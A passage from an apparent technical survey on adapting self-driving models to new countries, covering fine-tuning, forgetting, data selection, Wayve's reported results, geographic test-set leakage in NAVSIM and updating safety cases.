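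However, the Boston policy did drive on the wrong side, most likely because of what each policy learned from. In TerraZero, a car loses reward when its heading departs from the direction of the nearest lane, and the policy receives that direction from the map as an input. Following the lane direction therefore earns the same reward in Singapore as in Boston, whereas imitation does not favor learning to follow the lane direction over learning to keep right. This also helps explain why Wang and colleagues' self-play in Boston transferred poorly. Their reward has no term for lane direction, and their penalty keeps the policy's behavior close to that of someone who drives on the right.

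Wu and colleagues credit the transfer to random variation in vehicles and rewards. Their transfer tests changed only the source of the training maps, so they don't show which part of the method was responsible. A large supply of maps seems unnecessary, since a policy trained on five artificial towns came within 0.011 of the best average realism score.

TerraZero shows that a local rule can transfer well when it is part of the input, as lane direction is through the map. Many other rules are not on the map. For example, the simulator penalises any car that crosses the stop line on red, so a policy trained in it would wait at every red light, including those in Phoenix where local drivers turn right. TerraZero also has no camera input and needs a detailed map of every place where it trains or tests.

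### Models that work from images

Vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, use the camera images that these simulators omit. For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of driving videos from 63 countries and regions to train and test such models. In one test, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 200,000 examples from China alone and tested it everywhere else. They call this "leave-one-country-out", a name that usually means training on every country except one. In another test, they trained the model only on countries that drive on the right and tested it on countries that drive on the left.

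| Training data | Test region | Scene description | Driving decision | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | All regions | 93.7 | 29.5 | 51.2 | 65.4 |
| China | Europe | 92.6 | 12.7 | 57.6 | 67.5 |
| China | Japan and Korea | 92.5 | 12.8 | 57.4 | 67.2 |
| China | United States | 92.7 | 11.7 | 59.7 | 68.5 |
| China | Other countries | 92.0 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 70.3 |
| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 93.7 | 11.0 | 58.5 | 68.6 |

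All scores are out of 100. The driving decision is whether to speed up, brake or hold speed, and whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. If an answer has to get both parts right, random guessing among the nine combinations would score about 11. The models trained on only part of the world scored barely higher. GPT-5, a general model from 2025 with no special driving training, scored 22.4 on the main test.

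The overall score does not reflect this weakness, and even rises when the test region is new. Planning counts for 40 percent of the total and includes several measures of how closely a predicted path matches the real one. Most of those measures improved, but the score for the car's position one second ahead fell in three of the four regions where the China-trained model was tested. The test sets differ from row to row, so the improvement may only mean that some regions have easier roads. Testing the China-trained model in China would show the effect of geography more clearly, but the published results do not include such a test. The high scores for scene description should also be treated with caution, because a larger model from the same Qwen family wrote the reference descriptions. None of the models controlled a car, so their mistakes did not affect their later inputs.

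### Fine-tuning on local recordings

When zero-shot transfer doesn't work well enough, engineers usually collect driving data in the new place and continue training the existing model on it, which is called fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning starts from the model's existing weights, it needs far less data than training a new model. Engineers normally adjust the weights by small amounts at each step and stop when results on a separate set of local recordings no longer improve.

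A model's earlier training can matter as much as the local data used to retrain it. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares ways of preparing PilotNet, a small network that turns camera images into steering commands, for roads where traffic keeps left. When trained only on mirrored American images, PilotNet misread the real roads. Training it on mirrored images and then fine-tuning it on real left-hand driving cut steering error by 15.8 percent compared with fine-tuning the ordinary American model. The reduction was 7.2 percent for ResNet, a larger network. Mirroring images costs almost nothing, but lower steering error on recorded images doesn't guarantee better driving.

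Fine-tuning can teach a model only what the local recordings contain. A few weeks of recordings from a new city may include thousands of ordinary turns but no tram breakdowns or funeral processions.

### Training on all countries together

A developer can instead pool the data from every country and train one model on all of it:

total error = Σ_c *w*_c · error in country *c*

The weight *w*_c is usually proportional to the amount of data from country *c*. A country with 1 percent of the recordings then gets 1 percent of the weight, so the model can do badly there without much effect on the total. Engineers can raise the weight of countries with little data, but the model then does somewhat worse in countries with more.

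Pooling training data from different countries works well when the countries differ mainly in appearance. For example, Zhao and colleagues' sign recognisers got much better at recognising unfamiliar signs after training on images from around the world. According to Wang and colleagues, the British developer Wayve has found that a large model can drive without local training data in cities similar to those it was trained on, but still needs local recordings where traffic is distinctly different.

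Pooling recordings from different places causes a new problem when the same scene calls for different actions in each. Suppose 60 percent of the recordings at red lights come from places where drivers turn right on red, and 40 percent from places where they must wait. A model trained on these recordings without its location as an input will learn to turn about 60 percent of the time, which is wrong in both kinds of place. It needs its location as well as examples from each place.

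### Adapting perception without labels

Camera images from a new country are easy to collect, but paying people to mark every sign and pedestrian in them is expensive. A common alternative is self-training, in which the existing model labels the new images. Software keeps the high-confidence labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process. Clear views of a local bus can then help the model recognise the same bus at night or half hidden behind a van.

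Self-training can reinforce a model's errors, because the model also trains on predictions that are confident but wrong. If it mistakes a Japanese stop sign, which is a red triangle pointing down, for a give-way sign, each round of training strengthens that error. Self-training can help a model recognise new things, but it cannot teach the model a rule it never had.

Similar methods exist for planning. *RoCA* (2025) reports that when models were transferred between Boston and Singapore, those adapted without recorded human paths had lower collision rates in turning scenes than those fine-tuned directly on such paths.

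### Reading the local traffic code

The local traffic rules that a driving model lacks are already written down, and language models can read them. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that uses a language model to adapt a car's plan to local rules without further training. Its inputs are the car's current plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected and the local driver's handbook.

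For example, a car in New York City may plan to turn right at a red light. GPT-4, the language model, picks one or two keywords from the plan and the situation. A search then finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, so the model does not have to read irrelevant chapters. GPT-4 rewrites the plan to follow those paragraphs, which prohibit turning on red unless a sign permits it. A separate motion planner converts the new instruction into a path. Without the handbook, GPT-4 could not give accurate local instructions.

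Li and colleagues tested LLaDA with a planner that they had fine-tuned on Singapore data and moved to Boston, and its instructions reduced the planner's errors. They also showed 24 people eight cases, each with the relevant law. In 70 percent of the answers, people judged that the instruction strictly followed the law, and in 83 percent they found it very or extremely helpful. The 70 percent figure would be far too low for a car with no driver, because there would be nobody to ignore a bad suggestion. LLaDA used GPT-4, which is now an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

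A human driver using LLaDA has to notice that something is wrong before asking for help, a weakness that better language models won't remove. Li and colleagues left automatic detection of such moments to future work. In the New York example, one of the inputs is a honk from another car, but nobody would honk at an illegal turn on an empty street. A safer design would check every planned manoeuvre against the local rules, whether or not anything seems unusual.

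Later systems move in this direction. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes one planner that looks up the applicable rules and removes every manoeuvre that would break them before choosing among the rest, and another that separates binding laws from advice. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts laws and traffic scenes into the same set of categories before a language model turns the law into specific requirements for the car. In tests on Chinese traffic law, this reduced the number of rules the model invented. The team also used structured map data to build a layer of legal requirements for nine robotaxi regions in the United States and China. People can inspect such a layer before any car uses it, which is much harder with a rule that exists only in a network's weights. In road tests, the system monitored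 compliance on board in real time.

Written law leaves out much of what a driver has to learn. The handbook doesn't cover how small a gap Boston drivers will accept, or how to take a tight bend smoothly. A model still needs recordings or practice to learn these things.

### Forgetting the old domain

Training a driving model on data from a new country can damage what it learned in the old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same weights in both places, and training on the new data alone adjusts them to reduce errors in the new country without accounting for the errors this causes in the old one.

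The way to measure it is to retest the model in the source domain, on the same scenes as before:

forgetting = source score before retraining − source score after retraining

When a driving model is retrained for a new country, its average score on test scenes from the old one can hide the most important losses. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a German model for Phoenix, and it learns to turn right on red. If it now does so in Germany too, the error may affect so few German test scenes that the average barely changes. Developers therefore need to retest the model on a separate set of scenes for each rule that differs between the two countries.

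Several methods reduce forgetting. Engineers can mix old recordings into the new training data, so that training also corrects errors on home roads. They can penalise changes to the model's behaviour. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on for the new country. Switching off the add-on then restores the old model exactly.

NOMAD's penalty resembles a protection of this kind, but it compares the two policies only in scenes from the Singapore simulator, so it does not directly preserve the policy's behaviour on Boston streets. Wang and colleagues did not retest the adapted policy in Boston, so their results do not show how much it forgot. Forgetting matters a great deal if one model has to serve both cities, but it need not matter to a company that keeps the original policy for its Boston cars.

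### One global model or national versions

*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) proposes training one general base model and then fine-tuning it for each country. It argues that no single driving style suits every country, since defensive driving may work well among cautious drivers but badly among aggressive ones. Experts would rate possible trajectories for a country, a second model would learn to predict their ratings, and the driving model would be trained to produce trajectories with high predicted ratings. A further round of training would fit each national version to a particular vehicle. The paper leaves open how many ratings a country needs, what a national version would cost to maintain and who would be responsible for it.

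The main objection to national versions is maintenance. If a developer has a separate version for each of 30 countries, a new French rule requires one round of retraining and one set of tests. But if engineers find a fault in the base model, such as a failure to see fallen cyclists, they must correct and test all 30 versions. With a single global model, they correct the fault once, though they still have to test the result in all 30 countries. Complying with the new French rule also becomes more expensive, because retraining the global model for France can change how the car drives in Poland.

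A compromise is to share what is common across countries and keep local rules separate. One perception model can learn to recognise pedestrians and vehicles from every country's data, while a map layer or a small add-on supplies the rules for each place. This limits how much of the system a change in French law, for example, can affect, but it works only for differences that engineers can isolate. Following distance is hard to separate in this way because it depends on perception, prediction and planning together.

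The separation is even harder for cars that cross borders. A robotaxi in Lyon may never leave France, but a private car can drive from France into Germany at motorway speed. Its software then has to switch to German rules at the right point on the road without abruptly changing how it drives.

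## Choosing the data for adaptation and for testing

NOMAD needs only a map of the new city, but most ways of retraining a driving model need recordings made there. Test cars can record far more than a developer can afford to label, and most of it is ordinary driving that the model already handles. The developer therefore has to choose what to record, what to label and train on, and what to set aside for testing.

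### Listing what is new

Choosing the data starts with the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a robotaxi company is moving from an American city without trams to Lyon. Its engineers go through each heading of the ODD, then the French traffic code, and list what differs. Beside each difference, they note what their existing recordings contain.

| What Lyon adds | What the existing data contain | What the company needs |
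|---|---|---|
| Trams that share traffic lanes | Nothing | Recordings along the tram lines, by day and night |
| Priority for traffic from the right at unmarked junctions | Many unmarked junctions, all under American rules | Examples of driving under the French rule |
| No right turn on red unless a separate signal allows it | Thousands of red lights, with many legal right turns | Examples of waiting, and test scenes for this rule alone |
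| French signs | A few similar types | Images of every sign type, perhaps from a public collection |

The company has plenty of recordings of junctions and red lights, but they show drivers following American rules, so adding more of them would only strengthen the wrong response. Simply counting recordings would not reveal this problem.

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset contains all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in the ODD. Nobody can list all of these, and even a short list gives many combinations. For example, five conditions, such as weather and junction type, with four values each make 1,024 combinations. Engineers can instead check that every pair of values from different conditions occurs together somewhere in the data, which is only 160 pairs. They can then look more closely at combinations they know to be dangerous, such as cyclists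 crossing wet tram rails at night.

### How much random driving misses

The simplest way to fill the gaps is to drive around the new city and record everything. If a situation turns up at random, on average once every *T* hours, the probability that *h* hours of driving miss it entirely is:

P(miss) = e^(−*h*/*T*)

For a situation that occurs once in 1,000 hours, this gives:

| Hours recorded | Chance of missing it entirely | Average number of examples |
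|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 500 | e^(−0.5) = 61% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

A situation that occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving will appear about three times in 3,000 hours of recordings. Three examples are very little to train on, and using them all for training leaves none for testing. A new city also has many rare situations. If there are 20, each occurring once in 1,000 hours, then 500 hours of recordings will miss 12 of them on average, and the chance of recording all 20 is less than one in 100 million.

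The formula assumes that the recorded hours are a random sample of the driving the service will do. But test cars often repeat the same routes during office hours, and eight weeks of recording in spring will contain no snow, however many cars take part.

Developers can often collect examples faster by driving where the situation occurs. A car that drives past a school at closing time can record more children crossing in one afternoon than random driving would in weeks. For events that don't happen at predictable times, a developer can use customers' cars, if it has any in the country. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and together meet the situation ten times, with software that saves a clip whenever it detects the situation. If the software catches half of these cases and also saves one irrelevant clip every ten hours of driving, the company receives five useful clips a day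 and 1,000 irrelevant ones.

Better search software reduces this waste. *SearchAD* (2026) is a public test of how well such software finds rare objects in unlabelled driving images from a text description or an example picture. Very small and distant objects are particularly hard to find, and these include road debris and rare signs, which are among the things a developer most needs.

### Choosing what to label

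Some developers use rules to choose clips. For *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that learns from written explanations of driving decisions, the engineers selected clips in which the car makes a clear decision, such as changing lanes, then balanced the number of clips for each type of scenario. Rules find only the situations someone thought to specify, so other methods use models to rank the clips.

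One ranking looks for clips where the model is uncertain. If a model assigns the probability *p*ₖ to each possible path *k*, its uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −Σₖ *p*ₖ · log *p*ₖ

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compares its method with a baseline that selects clips by entropy, which is higher when the probabilities of the possible paths are closer to equal. With two possible paths, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, and 0.5 each gives 0.69. The baseline averages the entropy over every frame in a clip, ranks the clips and takes as many from the top as the budget allows. Averaging can hide a short moment of difficulty. A clip of 20 frames with an entropy of 0.1 in 19 of them and 1.5 in one averages 0.17, so it ranks below a clip with 0.3 throughout.

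High entropy may also mean only that both paths are fine, as at a fork where the car could go either way. Disagreement between models helps to separate this case from real ignorance. Engineers train several copies of a model from different random starting points and calculate:

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of the models' H

At the fork, two models may each give 0.5 to both paths, so their disagreement is zero. Behind a tram, one model may give braking a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is again 0.5, but the disagreement is 0.37, so this clip goes to the labellers first. Running several models over all the recordings takes several times as much computing as running one.

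Both rankings can select 50 clips of the same confusing junction. Coverage methods avoid this by spreading the selection out. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar clips lie close together. A common algorithm, farthest-first traversal, then works like this:

1. Measure the distance from each candidate clip to the nearest clip already in the training set.
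2. Add the candidate for which this distance is largest.
3. Update the distances and repeat until the budget runs out.

If the training set has one clip at position 0 on a line and the candidates lie at 1, 5, 6 and 10, the algorithm picks 10 and then 5. It will also pick a clip from a broken camera, because nothing else looks like it, so someone has to check the clips it picks.

Spreading out over everything wastes labels on scenes that the new city does not have. *Test-Time Coverage* (2026) instead selects training clips that lie close to scenes from the place where the model will drive. The quantity to reduce is:

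coverage gap = average, over target scenes, of the distance to the nearest training clip

The selection method's advantage over the competing methods grew with each city the team added to the target. The comparison measured how well the selected clips covered the target scenes, and better coverage alone does not show that a car will drive better there.

None of these rankings will put the red light in Lyon near the top, because the scene is familiar and the American model and its copies all confidently make the same illegal right turn. Engineers have to add such clips by hand, using the list of changed rules, whatever their rank.

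In practice, developers combine methods. *AXE* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving competition, started with about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 from a labelled pool of 10,000. The team first chose clips of manoeuvres that were scarce in its data, such as lane changes. It then trained a model and searched for clips similar to the scenes where that model scored badly, using labels, embeddings and descriptions written by a vision-language model.

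Rare or difficult clips are not always useful. *PAD* (2026) argues that such properties describe the clip and cannot establish how much it will improve a particular model. *LeCuration* (2026) uses farthest-first traversal to select recordings, but its team has not yet trained a model on them to test whether the selection helps. That test requires comparing a model trained on the selected clips with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

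### A worked case: RoCA

*RoCA*, from a team at Qualcomm, includes this comparison for moves between Boston and Singapore. The method adds a Gaussian process to an existing driving model. This process makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored ones and calculates a variance, which is high when no stored case is similar.

RoCA stores 112 groups of 64 typical scenes, each paired with a path from human driving. For a new scene, the driving model turns the camera images into an embedding, **e**, and RoCA picks the group that fits it best. It then compares **e** with the group's stored embeddings, **B**:

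σ² = κ(**e**, **e**) − κ(**e**, **B**) · κ(**B**, **B**)⁻¹ · κ(**B**, **e**) + noise

Here κ measures similarity, from 1 for identical scenes towards 0 for unrelated ones. With a single stored scene, the variance is 1 − κ² plus noise. Ignoring noise, a similarity of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. Because the formula does not include the stored paths, the variance measures distance from known scenes, and RoCA's selection is close to a coverage method.

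The team ranked the target city's training samples by variance and took the top 5, 10 or 15 percent. It then adapted SparseDrive, an existing driving model, either by ordinary fine-tuning or with RoCA's training method. Both methods used recorded human paths from the target city. The table shows results for the move from Boston to Singapore. Each cell gives the average distance between the planned and the human path over three seconds, followed by the percentage of plans that would hit another vehicle.

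| Share of Singapore data | Fine-tuning, random samples | Fine-tuning, selected samples | RoCA training, random samples | RoCA training, selected samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.891 m / 0.198% | 0.828 m / 0.192% | 0.707 m / 0.148% | 0.673 m / 0.135% |
| 10% | 0.839 m / 0.201% | 0.815 m / 0.172% | 0.656 m / 0.133% | 0.604 m / 0.113% |
| 15% | 0.823 m / 0.185% | 0.793 m / 0.166% | 0.633 m / 0.126% | 0.561 m / 0.102% |
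| All | 0.544 m / 0.114% | – | 0.492 m / 0.096% | – |

Selected samples beat random ones in every comparison, both when adapting from Boston to Singapore and the reverse. In Singapore, 10 percent of the data chosen by variance did better than 15 percent chosen at random, with a third fewer labels. In Boston, RoCA training on a selected 15 percent gave a path error within 2 mm of that from training on all the data.

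The training method mattered more than how the data was selected. With 5 percent of the Singapore data, selection reduced the path error of ordinary fine-tuning by 0.06 m, while switching to RoCA training reduced it by 0.18 m. The team compared its selection method only with random sampling, so a simpler coverage method might work as well.

Without adaptation, SparseDrive had a path error of 0.904 m and a collision rate of 0.174 percent in Singapore. Fine-tuning on small random samples made its paths more like those of local drivers, but its collision rate was slightly higher than before. The collision figures are weak evidence either way, because the validation set for both cities together has only about 6,000 samples, and a difference of 0.02 percentage points is about one sample.

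### What simulated data can fill

Engineers can also create the missing scenes in a simulator. They can put a tram in front of the car a thousand times, with different light and weather each time, and include crashes that no test driver should risk. The driving system can also learn a rule such as priority from the right this way, as long as someone has programmed the rule into the simulator.

A simulator cannot supply facts about Lyon that nobody has measured. Some drivers there will take priority when it isn't theirs, and others will wave the robotaxi through. Only real recordings can show how often each happens. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (2026) treats real driving as the foundation because it contains regional habits, and recommends calibrating simulated behaviour against it. A simulator also won't produce a situation that its designers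 never imagined, unless that situation arises by chance from other settings.

Some newer simulators generate video with a neural network, which can invent details of the city. The network in *ZYT-World* (2026) keeps only a short history, so a place soon drops out of it. If the car returned, the network would redraw the place from its general training, and the details might differ from the real street. *ZYT-World* therefore adds a memory of real views, trained on almost a million pairs of views. Without real views to draw on, a network trained mostly on other countries might generate a French-looking street with foreign lane markings.

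Synthetic scenes need checking before anyone trains on them. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) rejected scenes with faults such as conflicting routes and missing geometry, keeping 129,409 of 134,732. It combined these with 103,263 real scenes, so more than half of the training set was synthetic. Checks like these cannot detect a believable scene in which everyone drives as they do in Boston, for example, instead of as they do in the target country.

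### Setting the mix

Engineers next decide how often each recording should appear in training. Suppose the company has 50,000 hours from America and 500 from Lyon. Raising Lyon's share of the training from 1 percent to 20 percent means drawing each Lyon hour 25 times as often as each American hour, and the model may then fit the peculiarities of those 500 hours. Engineers usually try several proportions and compare the results on validation scenes from both places.

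Developers can also oversample rare events. One way to find these events is to score each clip by its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, as LeCuration does. Developers then sample high-scoring clips more often during training.

Oversampling gives a model more practice with rare scenes such as trams, but it can distort the probabilities the model learns if engineers choose which clips to repeat by their outcome. For example, if pedestrians waiting at the kerb step into the road 1 percent of the time and engineers show only those clips ten times, the model learns a probability of about 9 percent (10 in 109) and may brake for people who are only waiting. It is safer to repeat all the kerb clips, whatever the pedestrian did, or to correct the model's probabilities afterwards.

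### Wayve's figures

Wayve has published figures on how much local data it needed when it expanded to other countries. It began testing in the United States in October 2024 and collected 500 hours of American driving in eight weeks.

| Where | Local training data | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 hours | 5 times better than with none |
| United States | 500 hours | 40 times better |
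| Germany | None | 3 times better than in the first American tests |
| Japan, after one month | 1% of the data | 2 times better |
| Japan, after three months | 2% of the data | Up to 275% better in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain |

The American figures come from EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, which summarises a post by Wayve. The 40-fold gain most likely compares the final model with the original one, not with the 100-hour version. The article also reports that pass rates for American situations such as four-way stops and right turns on red rose as the training data grew from 10 to 500 hours. It describes the model's final performance as comparable to its performance in Britain. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, a copy of the company's press release, says only that the model is "approaching" that level.

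In its release, Wayve attributes the German result to more varied training data and reports that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than local data alone. But the model had already trained on American roads, where traffic also keeps right, so moving to Germany was easier than moving from Britain to America. Wayve (2025) had announced its German test centre only about a week before publishing the result, so the result may rest on little driving.

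EVMagz gives the Japanese figures as percentages but doesn't state the total. One percent would be 500 hours if the total were 50,000 hours, or 10,000 hours if it were a million.

None of these accounts defines "better". UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) describes the measure behind the first Japanese result only as the company's "internal metric". If that metric is the distance between safety-driver interventions, a 40-fold gain could mean going from one intervention per mile to one every 40 miles, or from one every 100 miles to one every 4,000. The accounts also omit the number of test hours and the kinds of mistakes that remained.

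Even a well-defined average would be a poor measure of rare events. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 hours, of which 99 are common, such as hesitating at four-way stops, and one is rare, such as passing a stopped school bus. If retraining cuts the common mistakes to 1.5 and leaves the rare one unchanged, the total falls 40-fold to 2.5, although the car passes stopped school buses as often as before. This outcome is quite likely after retraining on 500 hours of random driving, because the recordings may contain no stopped school buses.

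Wayve then tested one model much more widely in its AI-500 Roadshow, which aimed to reach 500 cities. The model drove in 90 cities in 90 days without retraining. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. By February 2026, the number of cities had passed 500, according to a funding announcement from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. The announcement describes the driving as "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning for each city.

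This looser use of the term includes cities for which Wayve had some training data. Its test fleet had never driven in 62 percent of the first 90 cities, but the company had some data from carmakers or other fleets for most of these. Only 14 percent of the 90, about 13 cities, were absent from the training data.

The roadshow is good evidence that the model can drive in many places with a supervisor on board. But Wayve's post gives no intervention rate, and 10,000 hours over 90 cities averages only about 111 hours per city. A local situation that occurs once in 1,000 hours would have about a 90 percent chance of not occurring in that time.

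The missing figures matter more because the model's decisions are hard to inspect. Shirouzu reports in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans* that Nissan is still assessing the system and plans to use it in a van in Japan in the year to March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called the system the "most advanced" but found it hard to see how the system makes decisions.

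### Holding back a test set

The developer also needs local test scenes that are not used in training. To measure how well a model works on new streets, engineers have to keep whole areas of the city out of the training data. Separating the data by drive is less reliable, because two drives may pass along the same street. Separating single images at random is worse still, because images taken half a second apart on the same drive are almost identical.

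Developers must also avoid using the final test set to choose training data. AXE chose training clips that resembled its model's failures, which is sensible, but a developer who takes those failures from the final test set will tune the model to that test. Test-Time Coverage has the same problem because it picks training data similar to the scenes on which the model will be tested. Developers usually avoid this by making these choices with a validation set and using the final test set only at the end. Even then, the test can only compare models and expose faults, because proving that serious crashes are rare enough takes far more driving.

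### Models that memorise places

The most widely used public test for models that plan directly from camera images did not separate its places. NAVSIMv1 draws on nuPlan, the four-city set of recordings that Vasudevan and colleagues used. The model receives one moment from a drive and plans the next four seconds, and a simulator scores the plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements:

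score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 · time to collision + 5 · progress + 2 · comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and researchers multiply the result by 100. A plan that leaves the road scores zero however good it is otherwise, because the rest of the score is multiplied by the term for staying on the road.

In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6 percent of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a geographic split that assigns whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing, which reduces the overlap to 0.2 percent. They then trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on the geographic one.

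Poh and colleagues compared the original and geographic versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. Unlike the geographic version, the original had often trained on other drives through the same places. Testing each version on its own test set would have been misleading because the two sets differ in difficulty; a model without cameras scored 2.3 points higher on the geographic one.

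| Model | Trained on original split | Trained on geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (cameras and lidar) | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF (cameras) | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR (cameras) | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP (own motion only) | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

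The last two columns are the best evidence that the models memorise places. For the three models with sensors, the original training set gives an advantage only where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction. If it simply improved driving in general, the advantage would appear everywhere. LTF did better elsewhere after geographic training, but this came almost entirely from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. Ego-MLP has no sensors for recognising places, and its loss is similar everywhere.

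Most of the lost points come from scenes that score zero. The share of these scenes rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7 to 5.5 percent for DrivoR. Sometimes a small difference in driving leads to a zero. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, the geographic versions of two models scored zero because they planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left and went off the road.

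DiffusionDrive and LTF also predict a map of their surroundings, including the roughly 65 percent that their sensors cannot see. Each map is scored by how much it overlaps with the true map, where 1 is a perfect match. After the original training, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible road and 0.65 on hidden road. After geographic training, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. The model works from a single moment, so accurate knowledge of hidden road can only come from training drives through the same place. Leaving the map task out of training did not remove the original training's advantage, so the models memorise places even when they are not trained to draw maps.

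A memorised layout can be wrong. Poh and colleagues describe a scene in which the original versions reproduced the recorded map of a place even though the cameras showed something else. This could happen in a real city after the council rebuilds a junction.

The finding also affects RoCA's results. The team used the standard split of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. About 85 percent of the places in that split overlap between training and testing, according to earlier work that Poh and colleagues cite. When Poh and colleagues trained SparseDrive, RoCA's base model, on a geographic split of nuScenes instead, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m and its collision rate from 0.08 to 0.79 percent. RoCA's adapted models had therefore probably trained on many of the streets where the team tested them. This matters less for the comparison between selected and random samples,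 since both could include streets from the test data, although a selection that covers more streets would benefit more.

### The dispute over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had earlier concluded the opposite, that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for high scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model there, its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They did the same with two artificial towns in Bench2Drive, where the model drives whole routes in a simulator, and its driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

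The Pittsburgh test used NAVSIMv2, which adds a second stage where software reconstructs each scene in 3D and renders it from positions away from the recorded path. A memorised path may be less useful in this stage because the car no longer starts where an earlier drive passed.

Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with different models on recorded scenes. Without Pittsburgh in their training data, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points on the city's NAVSIMv1 scenes and less than one point in the other cities. On the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 15.9. The team did not repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR or test any model on the re-rendered scenes.

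The evidence for memorisation is strong on recorded scenes, where the pattern appears in three models that use sensor data and follows the routes of the training drives, but the question is still open for re-rendered scenes. DrivoR's higher score when trained without Pittsburgh data is only weak evidence against memorisation, because NAVSIMv2 has just 174 recorded Pittsburgh scenes, from 19 drives, and the 3.7-point difference could be chance. Testing the same model on both kinds of scene, with several training runs, would help settle the question.

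How much it matters that a model has memorised the streets in its training data depends on where the car will drive. A robotaxi that stays in one district of Lyon will use the same streets every day, so memorising their layout helps until they change, and a test on those streets is a fair guide to how the service will perform. For a private car that may go anywhere in France, or a robotaxi service about to add a district, only a test on streets absent from the training data is informative.

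Even when training and test streets are separate, a test may not require the car to react to traffic. Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored images taken within 20 m of the car's position on earlier drives, so the model could not see the vehicles around it. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, against 93.7 with cameras. One reason is that the car's recorded speed and acceleration often show that the human driver had already begun to brake. On Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and drives much further, the same change cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. A developer testing a model for Lyon therefore needs longer drives in which the model has to respond to events such as a tram pulling out or a car arriving from the right.

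## Updating the safety case when the domain changes

When a robotaxi company retrains its model for Lyon, its existing safety case is still written for its American city. The claims in that case rest on evidence that depends on assumptions about where the car drives. For instance, a test may show that the car can stop for a stalled van from 35 mph on dry asphalt. If the new domain has faster roads, the result is still true but no longer supports the claim that the car stops in time.

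When a self-driving system moves to a new domain, engineers can update its safety case through a change impact analysis, in which they trace every difference between the two domains to the claims and evidence that depend on it. This avoids wasting years of work by starting again, or leaving some claims unsupported by keeping everything. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes the process as a partial hazard analysis and considers it necessary before any move to a new or expanded domain. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise current practice because records of failure-free driving are often either reused in full or discarded.

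### Change impact analysis

The analysis has five steps:

1. Compare the two ODDs attribute by attribute. Engineers list both under the same headings and note which attributes are the same, which have wider limits and which are new.
2. Revisit the hazards that each difference touches. A difference can create a hazard, make a known one more frequent or more severe, or leave people less time to avoid a crash.
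3. Revise the safety requirements, such as the distance at which the car must detect an obstacle.
4. Sort the existing evidence. A test result is reusable if the assumptions behind it still hold. It is reusable with an argument if an assumption has changed but engineers can show why the result still applies. Otherwise it is void in the new domain.
5. Fill the gaps with new tests, a redesign or a narrower ODD. A redesign is itself a change, so it goes through the same steps.

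A stop-sign detector illustrates the third and fourth steps. Hawkins (2025) works through this example in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for BSI, the British standards body. One requirement is that the detector correctly locates stop signs within 80 m in 95 percent of camera frames. The 80 m comes from the car's top speed and worst-case braking. The number of signs the detector may miss depends on how many the car passes in 1,000 miles.

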